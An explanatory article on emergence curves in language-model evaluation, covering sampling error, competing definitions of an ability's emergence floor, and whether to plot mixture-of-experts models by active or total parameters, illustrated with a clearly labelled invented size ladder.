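# Emergence curves: defining a floor in model accuracy against log parameter count, and testing whether the transition is real

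## What an emergence curve is

An emergence curve plots language models' accuracy on one task against the logarithm of their parameter count, with one point per model. On many tasks, accuracy rises steadily with model size. On others, small models do no better than guessing, but above some size accuracy begins to rise and continues until the largest models get most questions right. Researchers often read the emergence floor, the size at which the ability appears, off such a curve.

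People who test models for dangerous abilities care about these curves because an ability absent from every small model may appear in a larger one without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which made the idea widely known, noted that risks could emerge in the same way, including some that would appear only in future models.

### Size on a logarithmic axis

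A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine the model's output for a given input. Quanta Magazine (2024) loosely compares them to the ways words can be connected, and reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 1.5 billion parameters, usually written 1.5B.

A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token (a word or a fragment of one). A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, leaving most of its parameters idle. The parameters a model uses on a token are its active parameters. A dense model with 10B parameters has 10B active parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model might have 100B and use 10B of them on each token. Wei and colleagues explain that this design lets developers add parameters while keeping the amount of computation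 per input constant. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes, its total and its active parameter count, and could be plotted at either on the curve's horizontal axis.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1B to 2B is as wide as the step from 32B to 64B. Developers build models across such a wide range of sizes that a logarithmic axis is almost unavoidable. OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On an ordinary axis, seven of the eight would fall in the leftmost 8% of the plot, while on a logarithmic axis they spread over nearly two thirds of it. A size ladder is a set of models like this, tested on the same task and ideally from one family trained in the same way.

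### Chance level and sampling error

Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. It is 25% on four-option questions and close to zero when the model has to write the answer itself. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, has test items such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and a guess is very unlikely to be 1053. The flat part of an emergence curve is therefore at a different height for different kinds of test.

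Every point on the curve also carries a sampling error, because a test contains a limited number of questions and a different batch would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

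√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of p. To halve the error, a tester needs four times as many questions.

As an example, an invented ladder has eight models, with 0.5B to 64B active parameters, that each answer the same 200 four-option questions. The data are made up, but the calculations are done correctly.

| Active parameters (invented) | Right out of 200 | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
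|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 48 | 24% | 3.0 points | 18.1–29.9% |
| 1B | 53 | 26.5% | 3.1 points | 20.4–32.6% |
| 2B | 51 | 25.5% | 3.1 points | 19.5–31.5% |
| 4B | 60 | 30% | 3.2 points | 23.6–36.4% |
| 8B | 84 | 42% | 3.5 points | 35.2–48.8% |
| 16B | 130 | 65% | 3.4 points | 58.4–71.6% |
| 32B | 164 | 82% | 2.7 points | 76.7–87.3% |
| 64B | 172 | 86% | 2.5 points | 81.2–90.8% |

The dip between the invented 1B and 2B models is only two questions, too small to be meaningful. The 4B model's score looks like the start of the rise, but its interval still includes 25%, and guessing would produce 60 or more right answers about 6% of the time. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, a score of 30% would have an interval of roughly 28 to 32%, which excludes 25%. With only 200, the gain from 32B to 64B is also doubtful.

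The formula somewhat understates the error on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test results for which they knew the true accuracy. On tests of 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at the extremes, where p is 0 or 1, because it gives an error of zero. This matters for emergence curves because small models often score zero on open-answer tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other replacements. For a model with 0 right out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.9%. For the invented 4B model it runs from 24.1 to 36.7%, so the verdict there is unchanged.

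The other assumption is that the questions are independent, which is often false for real tests. Miller recomputed the standard error for models on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage, and found it was about three times the estimate that assumes independence. The 200 invented questions are assumed to be independent.

### The definition of 2022 and its table

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their curve, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above random, a rise that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They took the general idea, that changes in quantity can produce changes in quality, from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Two of them restated the definition for a wider audience in *Examining Emergent Abilities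 in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022), again describing an unpredictable surge at a specific scale. According to *Emergence* (2025), the original paper has more than 5,500 citations.

The few rows below come from the paper's table of abilities, which gives the scale at which each one emerged. The last column, which gives the next smaller model in the same family, comes from a separate list in the paper's appendix.

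| Ability | Family | Size listed | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13B | 6.7B |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175B | 13B |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.4B |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects (average) | GPT-3 | 175B | 13B |
| MMLU, 26 of the subjects | Gopher | 280B | 7.1B |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70B | 7.1B |
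| Word in Context (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | PaLM | 540B | 62B |

Gopher and Chinchilla come from DeepMind, and PaLM comes from Google. The last column affects how to interpret the sizes. Gopher has no model between 7.1B and 280B, a factor of almost forty, so its rise on those 26 subjects could have begun anywhere in that range. "Emerged at 280B" means that 280B was the first size tested at which the rise appeared.

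Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a benchmark that mixes 3-digit addition and subtraction with 2-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues saw GPT-3 rise above the floor of near-zero scores at 13B parameters, and LaMDA, a Google family, only at 68B (listed as 69B in the appendix). The gaps between tested model sizes do not explain this difference. The next smaller LaMDA model has 29B parameters, so LaMDA's rise came between 29B and 69B, while GPT-3's came between 6.7B and 13B. The two families therefore acquired roughly the same skill at sizes that differ by at least a factor of two, and probably more.

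The 13B listed for GPT-3 on addition is the size at which accuracy starts to rise, not the size at which the model could add reliably. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives accuracies on 3-digit addition of 1% for a 6B model, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. The model therefore still got most sums wrong at 13B, and reached high accuracy somewhere between 13B and 175B.

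Wei and colleagues write that better training data, a different architecture or a different training procedure could lower the scale at which an ability emerges, so that scale is not a fixed property of the ability. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 137B LaMDA and the 175B GPT-3 both scored near random, while the 62B PaLM scored above random with fewer parameters and less training compute. They suggest this may be because PaLM's data contained more code and more languages, but nobody had run the experiment that would separate the causes. Similarly, training models on tasks phrased as instructions first seemed to help only at 68B and above, but another group then got similar behaviour from an 11B model with a different architecture.

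Failure to emerge is just as provisional. On Word in Context, the 175B GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat guessing at 540B without the architectural changes they had proposed. A listed size is therefore best read as a fact about particular models, built in a particular year and prompted in a particular way. Claims such as "this ability needs 68B parameters" go beyond anything in the paper, which disclaims them.

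*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a definition of this kind rests on the shape of a graph and leaves out what happens inside the model. That seems a fair criticism of the word "emergent". It applies less to the curve itself, which is useful as a record of test results even without a theory of how the model produces them.

The term "emergence floor" has no agreed definition. Berti and colleagues find no consensus even on "emergent ability", and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, observe that some studies apply that term to anything a model can do without explicit training for it. Wei and colleagues had no formula for "near-random" either. Two of them sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand because they thought any rule would only encode the same subjective judgement. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities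 of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) is stricter and defines emergence for a particular combination of model, task, scoring metric and prompt, and only for the sizes tested. On the invented ladder, one reader could put the floor at 8B, the first model clearly above chance, and another at 32B, the first above 80%, so a reported floor is of little use without its definition.

### Four things that "the transition is real" can mean

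Disputes about emergence often turn on whether a transition is "real", and people who use the word are not always making the same claim.

They may mean only that the rise is not noise. This is easy to check on the invented ladder. The 8B model gets 84 answers right, more than five standard errors above the roughly 50 expected from guessing, and the larger models are further above it. Real tests can provide much weaker evidence. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues count as emergent, on logical arguments, has 32 questions. A model scoring 50% on it has a 95% interval from about 33 to 67%, which is wide enough to contain much of a curve. Sampling error also reflects only the choice of questions, not how much the score would vary if the same model were trained again.

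A stronger claim is that neither the plot's axis nor the scoring rule produced the shape. On the logarithmic axis, the invented models from 0.5B to 4B, all at or near chance, take up 43% of the width, so the curve looks like a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. On a linear axis, the same plateau takes up less than 6% of the width, and accuracy seems to shoot up from the left edge and then level off. Both plots are correct, but how long the plateau looks depends partly on the axis. The scoring rule can also affect the shape by hiding gradual progress in small models. Stanford HAI gives the example of a sum marked by exact match, where an answer wrong in one digit gets the same zero as an answer wrong by a billion. How many reported jumps owe their shape to this is disputed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the middle position that the choice of metric or a mixture of tasks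 partly explains many of them, while others reflect true transitions.

"Real" can also mean sharper than a smooth trend. A curve may rise far beyond noise, under a fair scoring rule, and still contain no break. Take the S-shaped function

accuracy = 25% + 63% / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − 3.65)))

where x is the base-2 logarithm of the size in billions, so that x rises by one with each doubling. It has no jump or corner anywhere, and it passes within a point and a half of all eight invented accuracies, well inside their standard errors. The invented ladder therefore shows a large rise and offers no evidence of a threshold. A smooth curve chosen after the fact is admittedly a low bar, and eight points could not rule out a modest break either. But a steep stretch on an emergence curve is what an ordinary S-curve looks like in the middle.

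The last claim is that nobody could have forecast the rise from smaller models. This is separate from sharpness, though the two usually occur together. A sharp change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford and a critic of the strong claims, denies both sharpness and unpredictability when he tells Quanta Magazine that the transition is more predictable than people think, but one could accept either denial without the other. The rise in the invented ladder is smooth but still hard to forecast. A straight line fitted to its four smallest models, against log size, predicts about 32% at 16B, where the model scores 65%. A flat line at 26.5% fits those four about as well as their sampling errors require, and it predicts that the ability never appears. The S-curve fits all eight results very well, but someone with only the first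 four would have had no reason to pick it over dozens of other curves.

That leaves open whether some other measurement on the small models would have predicted the rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tries to find one by giving small models extra training on the task and fitting a law to how they respond. It tests the law by fitting it only to checkpoints of a 3B model and comparing the forecast with the actual results of the 7B and 13B models. So anyone who claims that a transition was unpredictable has to specify what the forecaster was allowed to measure, and plain accuracy on the small models is about the least informative choice.

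## Active parameters, total parameters or compute on the horizontal axis

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 25% plus one percentage point for every billion parameters. This rule gives the following accuracies at the sizes in the invented ladder.

| Size | Accuracy under the rule | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.5% | – |
| 1B | 26% | 0.5 points |
| 2B | 27% | 1 point |
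| 4B | 29% | 2 points |
| 8B | 33% | 4 points |
| 16B | 41% | 8 points |
| 32B | 57% | 16 points |
| 64B | 89% | 32 points |

On a linear axis these points lie on a straight line. On a logarithmic axis they form a long plateau followed by a steep rise, because each step to the right adds twice as many parameters as the last. The economist Gary Smith used this effect to criticise the graphs of Wei and colleagues. Some readers objected that a straight line must eventually pass 100%, as this one does at 75B. In Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2*, he therefore replaced it with a curve that levels off. The new curve has diminishing returns at every size, yet on a logarithmic axis it still seems to rise sharply beyond 10B.

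A curve's slope on a logarithmic axis is proportional to its slope on a linear axis multiplied by model size. The curve therefore bends upwards on the logarithmic axis whenever the gain per parameter falls more slowly than one over the size. In the invented results from the first section, the gain per billion parameters is nearly constant between 2B and 16B, at 2.3, then 3, then 2.9 points, so the take-off over that range comes almost entirely from the logarithmic axis. Above 16B, the gain per billion drops to 1.1 points and then to 0.1.

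Smith also concludes that simple extrapolation predicts such changes perfectly. This is true for a formula, but test scores have sampling error. With 200 questions per model, the slope of a straight line fitted to the four smallest models under the one-point rule would have a standard error of about 1.2 points per billion parameters, which is larger than the slope itself.

A logarithmic axis is usually the right choice, because developers want to know how much accuracy will improve the next time they double the parameter count. Smith accepts this and calls both of his graphs sensible. But an upward bend on a logarithmic axis is weak evidence of a qualitative change. Researchers who claim such a change should at least show that a constant gain per billion parameters fits the results worse.

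### How to count active parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst also has to choose which size to plot. Take Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral with 47B total and 13B active parameters. Each of its layers contains eight experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. All tokens use the remaining parts, such as the attention layers. If the shared parts have S parameters and one expert, summed over all layers, has E, then

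S + 8E = 47B and S + 2E = 13B,

so E is about 5.7B and S about 1.7B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the same method with rounder parts, 5B shared and 5.25B per expert, but those add up to 15.5B active parameters instead of 13B. On a logarithmic axis that slip moves the model by a quarter of a doubling, which is small compared with the gap between its active and total sizes.

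In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameter count reflects the computation per token, while the total count reflects the memory required. Idle experts add no computation, but they still take up memory because the next token may be routed to any of them.

The choice of axis can also create or remove a jump without any change in the models' answers. Suppose that the invented models up to 8B are dense and that the larger ones are mixture-of-experts models with ten times as many total parameters as active ones. Accuracy then rises by 23 points in one doubling of active parameters, from 8B to 16B. The same rise covers 4.3 doublings of total parameters, from 8B to 160B, at about 5 points per doubling.

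Training compute is a third option, commonly approximated as six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. If every model on the ladder trains on the same number of tokens, the compute axis is just the active-parameter axis with new labels. If developers increase tokens in proportion to size, a rise in accuracy that spans a tenfold increase in size spans a hundredfold increase in compute. Unlike size, compute accounts for unequal training. A small model with an unusually long training run sits further to the right, whereas on a size axis it would just look unusually good. But compute ignores the idle experts, and whether those matter depends on the task.

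### Factual recall follows total size

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the sizes of closed models from the number of obscure facts they know. Li argued that a model can often work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but can only know the founding year of a minor university if it has stored that fact. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the subfield of little-cited computer scientists, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. A model's score is the average of its accuracies on the seven tiers. Wrong answers carry no penalty, a rule Li adopted after an outside re-analysis of an earlier version.

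Li then fitted straight lines to accuracy against the base-10 logarithm of size in billions. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Models | Number | Accuracy at 1B on the fitted line | Gain per tenfold size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open models | 93 | 24.2% | 15.9 points | 0.91 |
| Dense | 52 | 24.5% | 15.1 points | 0.88 |
| Mixture-of-experts, by total parameters | 41 | 28.2% | 14.5 points | 0.67 |
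| Mixture-of-experts, by active parameters | 41 | 45.3% | 14.4 points | 0.41 |

For the mixture-of-experts models, total size is clearly the better predictor of accuracy. Knowing total size reduces the typical scatter in accuracy by about 42%, compared with 23% for active size. The difference in intercepts matters even more for an emergence curve. On the fitted lines, a mixture-of-experts model with 10B active parameters scores about 60% and a dense 10B model scores about 40%. At these slopes, a 20-point gap corresponds to roughly a twentyfold difference in size, so a floor read off the active-parameter axis would appear about twenty times lower for the mixture-of-experts models. On the total-parameter axis, the two lines stay within 2 to 4 points of each other.

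Li's selection of questions may favour total size somewhat. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six landmark models of increasing size, and dropped the 15% or so that a larger landmark got wrong after a smaller one had got them right. One landmark is a dense 32B model, and the next is Alibaba's 235B Qwen model, which uses only about 22B parameters on each token. Dropping questions that the dense model got right and the sparse one got wrong therefore removes some of the evidence for active parameters. Li refitted the line with each model left out in turn, and R² barely moved, to 0.907. This suggests that the landmarks' own scores don't distort the fit much, but it doesn't test the filter, because the questions stay the same. The advantage of total size is probably too large for the filter to explain, though only a new set of questions could settle this.

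Within each of the seven difficulty tiers, accuracy follows an S-curve against log size, and each curve has its midpoint at a different size. Some of this spacing is built in, since the landmark models defined the tiers. The fourth tier gains 29.7 points per tenfold increase in size, while the easiest gains 7.2 and the hardest 2.2. Averaged together, the seven curves form an almost straight line. Accuracy on a broad exam can therefore rise smoothly even if accuracy on parts of it rises fairly steeply.

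### Visual reasoning and the case for active parameters

In *WOVEN*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the axis. They tested 38 models that accept images as well as text on 6,228 four-option questions about how an action changes a scene. A question might show a room and ask which picture results when the camera turns left, or show two pictures and ask what happened in between. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got 65.8% right, against 92.3% for people.

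The data include three pairs of models, each made up of a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family with similar total parameter counts.

| Family | Dense model | Accuracy | Mixture-of-experts model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 32B | 55.2% | 30B total, 3B active | 42.8% | 12.4 points |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 57.8% | 26B total, 4B active | 43.9% | 13.9 points |
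| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 33.3% | 35B total, 3B active | 22.5% | 10.9 points |

Fan and colleagues infer that visual world modelling tracks active parameters, and that any plot comparing dense and sparse models must use the active count. The three gaps are similar enough that their mean differs significantly from zero in a t-test (p = 0.005, or 0.03 after correction for seven tests). However, three pairs is a very small sample, and two of them come from the same company.

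The pairs show that total size is not enough to predict accuracy on this task, but they don't show that active size is enough. Testing that would take models with equal active sizes and different total sizes, and the nearest comparison in the same data suggests that active size is not enough either. The sparse Qwen3-VL model with 3B active parameters scored 42.8%, while the dense 8B model in its family scored 33.1%. Accuracy across the four Qwen3-VL models rises at every step in order of total size (33.1, 42.8, 55.2 and 58.5%), but not in order of active size (42.8, 33.1, 58.5 and 55.2%). Interpolation between the dense 8B and 32B models on a logarithmic scale suggests that the 3B-active model performs like a dense model of about 15B. That is five times its active size and half its total size, so neither count matches its dense equivalent.

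The Qwen3.5 pair has a separate problem, because its overall gap may have little to do with how well the models understand scenes. The sparse model scored 22.5%, more than four standard errors below chance, which guessing alone would almost never produce. On questions about the outcome of a physical event, it got 4.2% right. It may have been biased toward certain wrong options or failed to answer in the expected format, and Fan and colleagues ran this family with its reasoning mode switched off. The two models scored almost the same when the task was to infer the action from the pictures before and after, at 67.0% for the sparse model and 67.8% for the dense one.

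### Does knowledge against computation explain the difference?

The two results would be consistent if knowledge depended on storage and reasoning depended on computation. A fact can be stored in any expert, so knowledge should depend on total parameters. But each token is processed by only the active parameters, so performance on problems that need a lot of computation per token should depend on those.

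There is some theory behind the second half of this. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's error with three terms:

N^(−2β/d) + N/n + R/n

Here N is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, β the smoothness of the function to be learned and d the intrinsic dimension of the data. The first term shrinks as the active part of the model grows. The second is the added error from fitting more parameters to limited data. The last is the added error from learning which experts to use, and R grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Idle experts therefore add little to the bound, but they don't reduce the first term either. Ignoring R and choosing the best N gives an error that falls as n^(−2β/(2β + d)), the same rate as for a dense network. However, this result is about learning smooth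 functions, and a long list of unrelated facts is far from smooth.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) provide the best experimental evidence in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained their own models, which avoided most of the differences between commercial families, and used the same 125 billion tokens for every model in the main comparison. They varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and the number in use from 2 to 16, so they could increase the total parameters while keeping the active parameters fixed.

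Accuracy rose steadily with more experts on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting their training text. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak accuracy on the maths problems, but Nakamura and colleagues found no such dependence on active parameters in the other two tests. The pattern persisted after reinforcement learning and when the models used extra computation to answer.

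The explanation is partly right but too simple. Accuracy on the maths problems peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6B total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Larger models may have done worse because they had too little data for their size, and with a longer training run the decline might start at a larger size. Extra experts also improved maths accuracy when the active parameter count was small, and denser models overtook sparser ones only at larger active counts. So total parameter count also contributes to reasoning, up to a point, which is consistent with the Qwen3-VL model outscoring a dense model with more active parameters.

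The horizontal axis could also show depth. A model that answers without writing out its steps has to carry out any chain of dependent steps within its layers, so the number of layers could matter more than either parameter count. Nakamura and colleagues gave every model 16 layers, which prevents depth from confounding their comparison but leaves this possibility untested.

Two numbers may describe a sparse model better than one. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), fits to models trained on the same number of tokens score 0.926 with total parameters alone and 0.641 with active parameters alone, where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding a measure of sparsity raises the score to 0.983 for total parameters and 0.944 for active parameters. The active-parameter fit improves mostly because active size and sparsity together nearly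 determine the total. These fits concern general training performance, and a particular ability could behave differently.

Total parameters are the better axis for factual recall. For reasoning, it is fairer to show one plot against total parameters and another against active parameters, or to label each sparse model with both counts. A floor stated in active parameters should apply only to models of similar sparsity.

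### Ladders that mix families and generations

Choosing the right count does not help much if the models differ in other ways. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families on stories about mistaken beliefs. In each story, one person puts an object in one place, such as a box, and another person moves it to a second place, such as a basket. The first person either sees the move or doesn't. A model answers correctly if it assigns a higher probability to the place where the first person should expect to find the object than to the other place, so chance is 50%.

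The models averaged 56.4%, against 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues regressed accuracy on the logarithm of parameter count, the logarithm of training tokens and whether the model had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Only parameter count had a significant effect, with accuracy rising about 8 points (standard error 2) for each tenfold increase. Together the three factors accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy. Token counts mostly vary between families, and with only five families the regression had little power to detect an effect of training data.

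The best model, the 13B version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, scored 74.5% and beat the 32B version. The floor therefore depends heavily on how one reads the plot. If it is the size of the smallest tested model above a 70% cut-off, it is 13B at most. If it is the size at which the regression line crosses 70%, it is about fifty times the geometric mean size of the models in the sample. The 13B result is good evidence that 13B parameters can be enough, but very little evidence of how a typical 13B model will perform.

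Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can move a model far up or down the plot. Li used the fitted line in reverse to estimate each open model's size from its score. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scored like a model of about 490B, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109B total parameters, scored like one of 18B. Li suspects heavy post-training in the first case and training to refuse questions in the second. Refusals alone can lower a score substantially. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it also declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. On an emergence curve, that drop would look like a lost ability. The 93 models used for the fit exclude those with extreme refusals or damage from post-training. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating sizes, but the fit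 then shows less scatter than there is across all the models that companies release.

Accuracy also depends on release date, much more on some tests than on others. Li fitted accuracy to log size and release date together to estimate the monthly gain in accuracy at a fixed model size.

| Test | What it contains | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 points |
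| Li's probes | Obscure facts | 0.13 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 1.99 points |

On Li's own probes, the estimated gain over time for models of the same size is statistically indistinguishable from zero, based on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Small models have barely improved at storing facts, so a floor on factual recall should stay roughly the same across model generations. On GPQA Diamond, however, models of the same size gain 24 points in a year. If a curve combines last year's small models with this year's large ones, that gain would look like an effect of size.

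The floor can also rise from one model family to the next. On the visual questions of Fan and colleagues, the smallest dense Qwen2.5-VL model to score above 40% has 7B parameters. In the newer Qwen3-VL family, the dense 8B model scores 33.1%, and the smallest dense model above 40% has 32B parameters. In Qwen3.5, with reasoning switched off, the dense 27B model scores 33.3%, and no dense model in the test reaches 40%.

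On MMLU, the floor has clearly fallen since Wei and colleagues listed 175B for GPT-3's average in 2022, but estimates of how far vary widely. Li mentions a common claim that a 7B model from 2026 matches a 70B model from 2023, a tenfold reduction in three years. Li also cites the "Densing Law", which holds that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. That would be a reduction of more than a thousandfold over three years, so the two figures can't both describe MMLU. The regression shows a gain of 0.58 points a month, or about 7 points a year. If MMLU scores rise by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size, as scores on Li's probes do, each year's gain is equivalent to nearly tripling model size. Over three years, that implies a reduction of about 25-fold, which is between the other two estimates.

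Even the tenfold reduction would bring GPT-3's 175B to under 20B. The regression can't locate the present floor because it relies on developers' published scores, which rarely include very small models that score near chance. Finding the floor would require testing a new series of small models of increasing size, all with the same prompts.

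## Ways to define the floor

Even with a good set of models and identical prompts, the floor depends on the rule used to read it off the curve. On the invented ladder, reasonable rules give floors from about 3B to 64B parameters.

| Rule | Floor on the invented ladder |
|---|---|
| First model significantly above chance, 200 questions | 8B |
| The same, if the percentages came from 2,000 questions | 4B |
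| First model above 50% | 16B |
| First model above 80% | 32B |
| First model whose 95% interval lies wholly above 80% | 64B |
| First model to reach half of the best score | 16B |
| First model to reach 80% of the best score | 32B |
| Breakpoint of a fitted hinge | about 3.1B |
| Size at which a fitted S-curve has covered a tenth of the distance from chance to a perfect score | about 5B |

### The first model significantly above chance

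The definition of Wei and colleagues, which *Emergence* still quotes in 2025, puts the floor where accuracy leaves chance. An exact binomial test makes this precise by giving the probability that a guesser would do at least as well as the model. If a guesser gets each of n questions right with probability c, the probability of k or more right answers is

P = Σ C(n, i) · c^i · (1 − c)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n,

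where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The floor is the smallest model for which P is below 5%.

On 200 four-option questions, a model needs at least 61 right answers, a score that random guessing would reach 4.6% of the time. The invented 4B model got 60, which guessing would reach 6.3% of the time, so it misses by one question. The 8B model got 84, which guessing would reach about once in nine million attempts, so the floor is 8B.

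However, this floor depends on the length of the test. In the next table, the invented percentages stay the same and only the number of questions changes.

| Questions | Right answers needed | As a percentage | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 45% | 16B |
| 200 | 61 | 30.5% | 8B |
| 2,000 | 533 | 26.7% | 4B |
| 20,000 | 5,102 | 25.5% | 1B |

With 20,000 questions, the 1B model's 26.5% becomes significant, while the larger 2B model misses significance by two answers. A floor at 1B would be correct in that the model isn't purely guessing, but a model that inaccurate has no practical use. Real ability can also go undetected on a short test. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would pass the 200-question test slightly less than half the time, and would need a test of nearly 500 questions to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

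Testing several models also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If the four smallest models were all guessing, there would be a 17% probability that at least one passed and became the floor. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of models tested, and the invented 8B model still passes easily.

The test also needs the right value of c. If 30% of the correct answers are option B, a model that always answers B scores 30% regardless of the question. When models write their own answers, c is close to zero and almost any success is statistically significant. For example, the 6B GPT-3 model would count as able to do three-digit addition even though it scored 1%.

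### The benchmark dose

Toxicologists had the same problem with the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest tested dose at which exposed animals show no significant increase in harm over unexposed ones. The equivalent on the invented ladder is 4B, the largest model not significantly above chance, and the significance floor is the next size up. A study with fewer animals is less likely to detect harm, so it tends to give a higher level. Similarly, a developer who tests for a dangerous ability with 20 questions instead of 200 would find no sign of it in the invented 8B model.

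Toxicologists developed the benchmark dose as an alternative. They choose an effect size in advance, often a 10% extra risk, fit a curve to the results at all doses, and read off the dose that produces this effect. Extra risk is the increase over the background rate as a share of the largest possible increase. On a four-option test, the background rate is 25% and the largest possible increase is 75 points, so a 10% effect corresponds to an accuracy of 32.5%.

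The S-curve from the first section reaches 32.5% at about 5.0B parameters. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.6B to 6.8B with 200 questions per model, and 4.5B to 5.5B with 2,000. This is a clear improvement on the significance floor, because more questions narrow the interval without steadily lowering the estimate. Toxicologists usually base safety limits on the lower end of the interval. For a dangerous ability tested with 200 questions, the same caution would mean treating 3.6B as the size at which it might appear.

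The estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. With only eight models, other curves would fit about as well but cross 32.5% at somewhat different sizes, and the interval above doesn't account for that uncertainty.

### A fixed cut-off

Most studies use a simpler definition, in which the floor is the first model above a stated accuracy. On the invented ladder, a 50% cut-off gives 16B, where accuracy is 65%, and an 80% cut-off gives 32B, where it is 82%. This definition is easy to understand, and the cut-off can reflect what a user needs. But the meaning of a cut-off depends on the format of the test. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. A model that scores 50% therefore knows a third of the answers, and one that scores 40%, the cut-off used for the visual questions of Fan and colleagues, knows only a fifth.

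Sampling error also affects where this floor falls. The interval for the invented 32B model runs from 76.7% to 87.3%, so its true accuracy may be below 80%. Requiring the whole interval to be above the cut-off moves the 80% floor to 64B and leaves the 50% floor at 16B. Under this stricter rule, longer tests again produce lower floors.

The true crossing usually lies between two tested sizes, as with the sizes that Wei and colleagues listed. For the 50% floor of 16B, a straight line between the 8B and 16B results on the logarithmic axis reaches 50% at 10.2B, and the S-curve reaches it at 10.4B. If the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap on the logarithmic axis, the reported floor is typically too high by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio between the two sizes. That factor is 1.4 when each model is twice the size of the one before, and 3.7 between GPT-3's 13B and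 175B models. Sampling error can put the crossing outside the gap, as it would if the 32B model's true accuracy were 79%.

The choice of cut-off can matter more than any of this. Suppose the error rate falls with size as a·N^(−α), a common form for scaling laws. A model reaches accuracy τ when a·N^(−α) = 1 − τ, and solving for N gives

N = (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α).

With α = 0.5, a = 2 and N in billions, accuracy reaches 50% at 16B, 80% at 100B and 90% at 400B. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% divides the permitted error by 5, which multiplies the floor by 5², or 25. The factor would be 5 with α = 1 and 625 with α = 0.25. The curve is smooth at all of these sizes, and two researchers using different cut-offs could correctly report floors of 16B and 400B from it.

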